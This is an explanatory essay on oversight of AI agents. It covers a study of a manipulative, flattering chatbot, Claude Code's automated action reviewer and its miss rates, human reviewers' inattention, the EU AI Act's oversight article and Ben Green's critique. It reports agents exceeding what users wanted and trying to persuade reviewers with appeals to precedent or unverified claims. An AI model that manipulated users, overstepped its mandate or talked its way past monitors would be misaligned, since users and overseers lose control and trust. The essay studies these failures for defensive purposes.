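Requiring more effort from people doesn't always protect them better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative techniques to steer their choices. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. A warning that also required a written response had no detectable benefit over no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the written response could still have helped or hurt somewhat. Writing a reply may take attention away from the recommendation, but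 this explanation is untested.

The plain warning worked even though people did not become noticeably better at recognising manipulation. They may have just become warier. The 18-point fall covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warning would also put people off good ones. The program that detected manipulation agreed with the experiment's script only about 80% of the time, and *AI Watchdog* describes such a monitor as "a second layer of persuasion" that somebody could misuse.

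### Reviews without the agent's reasons

A company can also prevent an agent from persuading the reviewer by hiding the agent's rationale. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results.

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. When the reviewing model was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The first comparison is rare direct evidence that a reviewer can do better without the agent's words. However, Anthropic doesn't report the size of the difference, and it removed the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the improvement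 may come partly from removing the tool results or from shortening the text.

The chosen design still missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading a real instruction or approval. Hiding the agent's appeal to precedent can't prevent that kind of error.

Hiding an agent's rationale from the reviewer also hides good reasons for the action. Suppose the database agent has checked every report and found that none of them reads the twelve tables. A reviewer who can't see that finding has to either refuse a safe deletion or approve it blindly. Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but most of the 10,000 were presumably routine and needed no special justification. The check would probably block more actions wrongly if they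 were unusual and safe for a reason the reviewer couldn't see.

A blocked agent learns why and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. A reviewer could instead see the agent's reasons only after refusing, so that a good reason could still get a safe action approved. But bad reasons might be most dangerous at that point, since unverified claims in *The Follow-Up Effect* usually worked better on model reviewers after a first reply. A safer compromise would be for the harness to fetch the evidence and show it without the agent's argument. None of these arrangements appears to have been tested on people reviewing an agent's actions.

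An inattentive person adds little safety to an automated check. In the study where testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic reports that its automated check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through. The testers blocked only six of those 116, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, but that advice is sound only if users read those requests far more carefully than the testers did.

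### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. These probably include an agent that asks a recruiter to reject an applicant because recruiters rejected forty similar ones, but not the database agent.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

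The limited effect of Skitka's training suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say what share of errors a reviewer should catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, including in policing.

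Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency that adopted it to the person who signed off.

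The experiments on approval support much of Green's first argument, since people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best of Hossain and colleagues' screens. But they approved more than half with the plainest screen, so people's ability to oversee an agent depends partly on what a company shows them. Green's second argument applies even when the screen is fairly good, because a company can still cite the reviewer's approval after something goes wrong.

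Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Few companies could meet the same standard for AI agents with published research, since even Hossain and colleagues tested each screen on only 20 volunteers.
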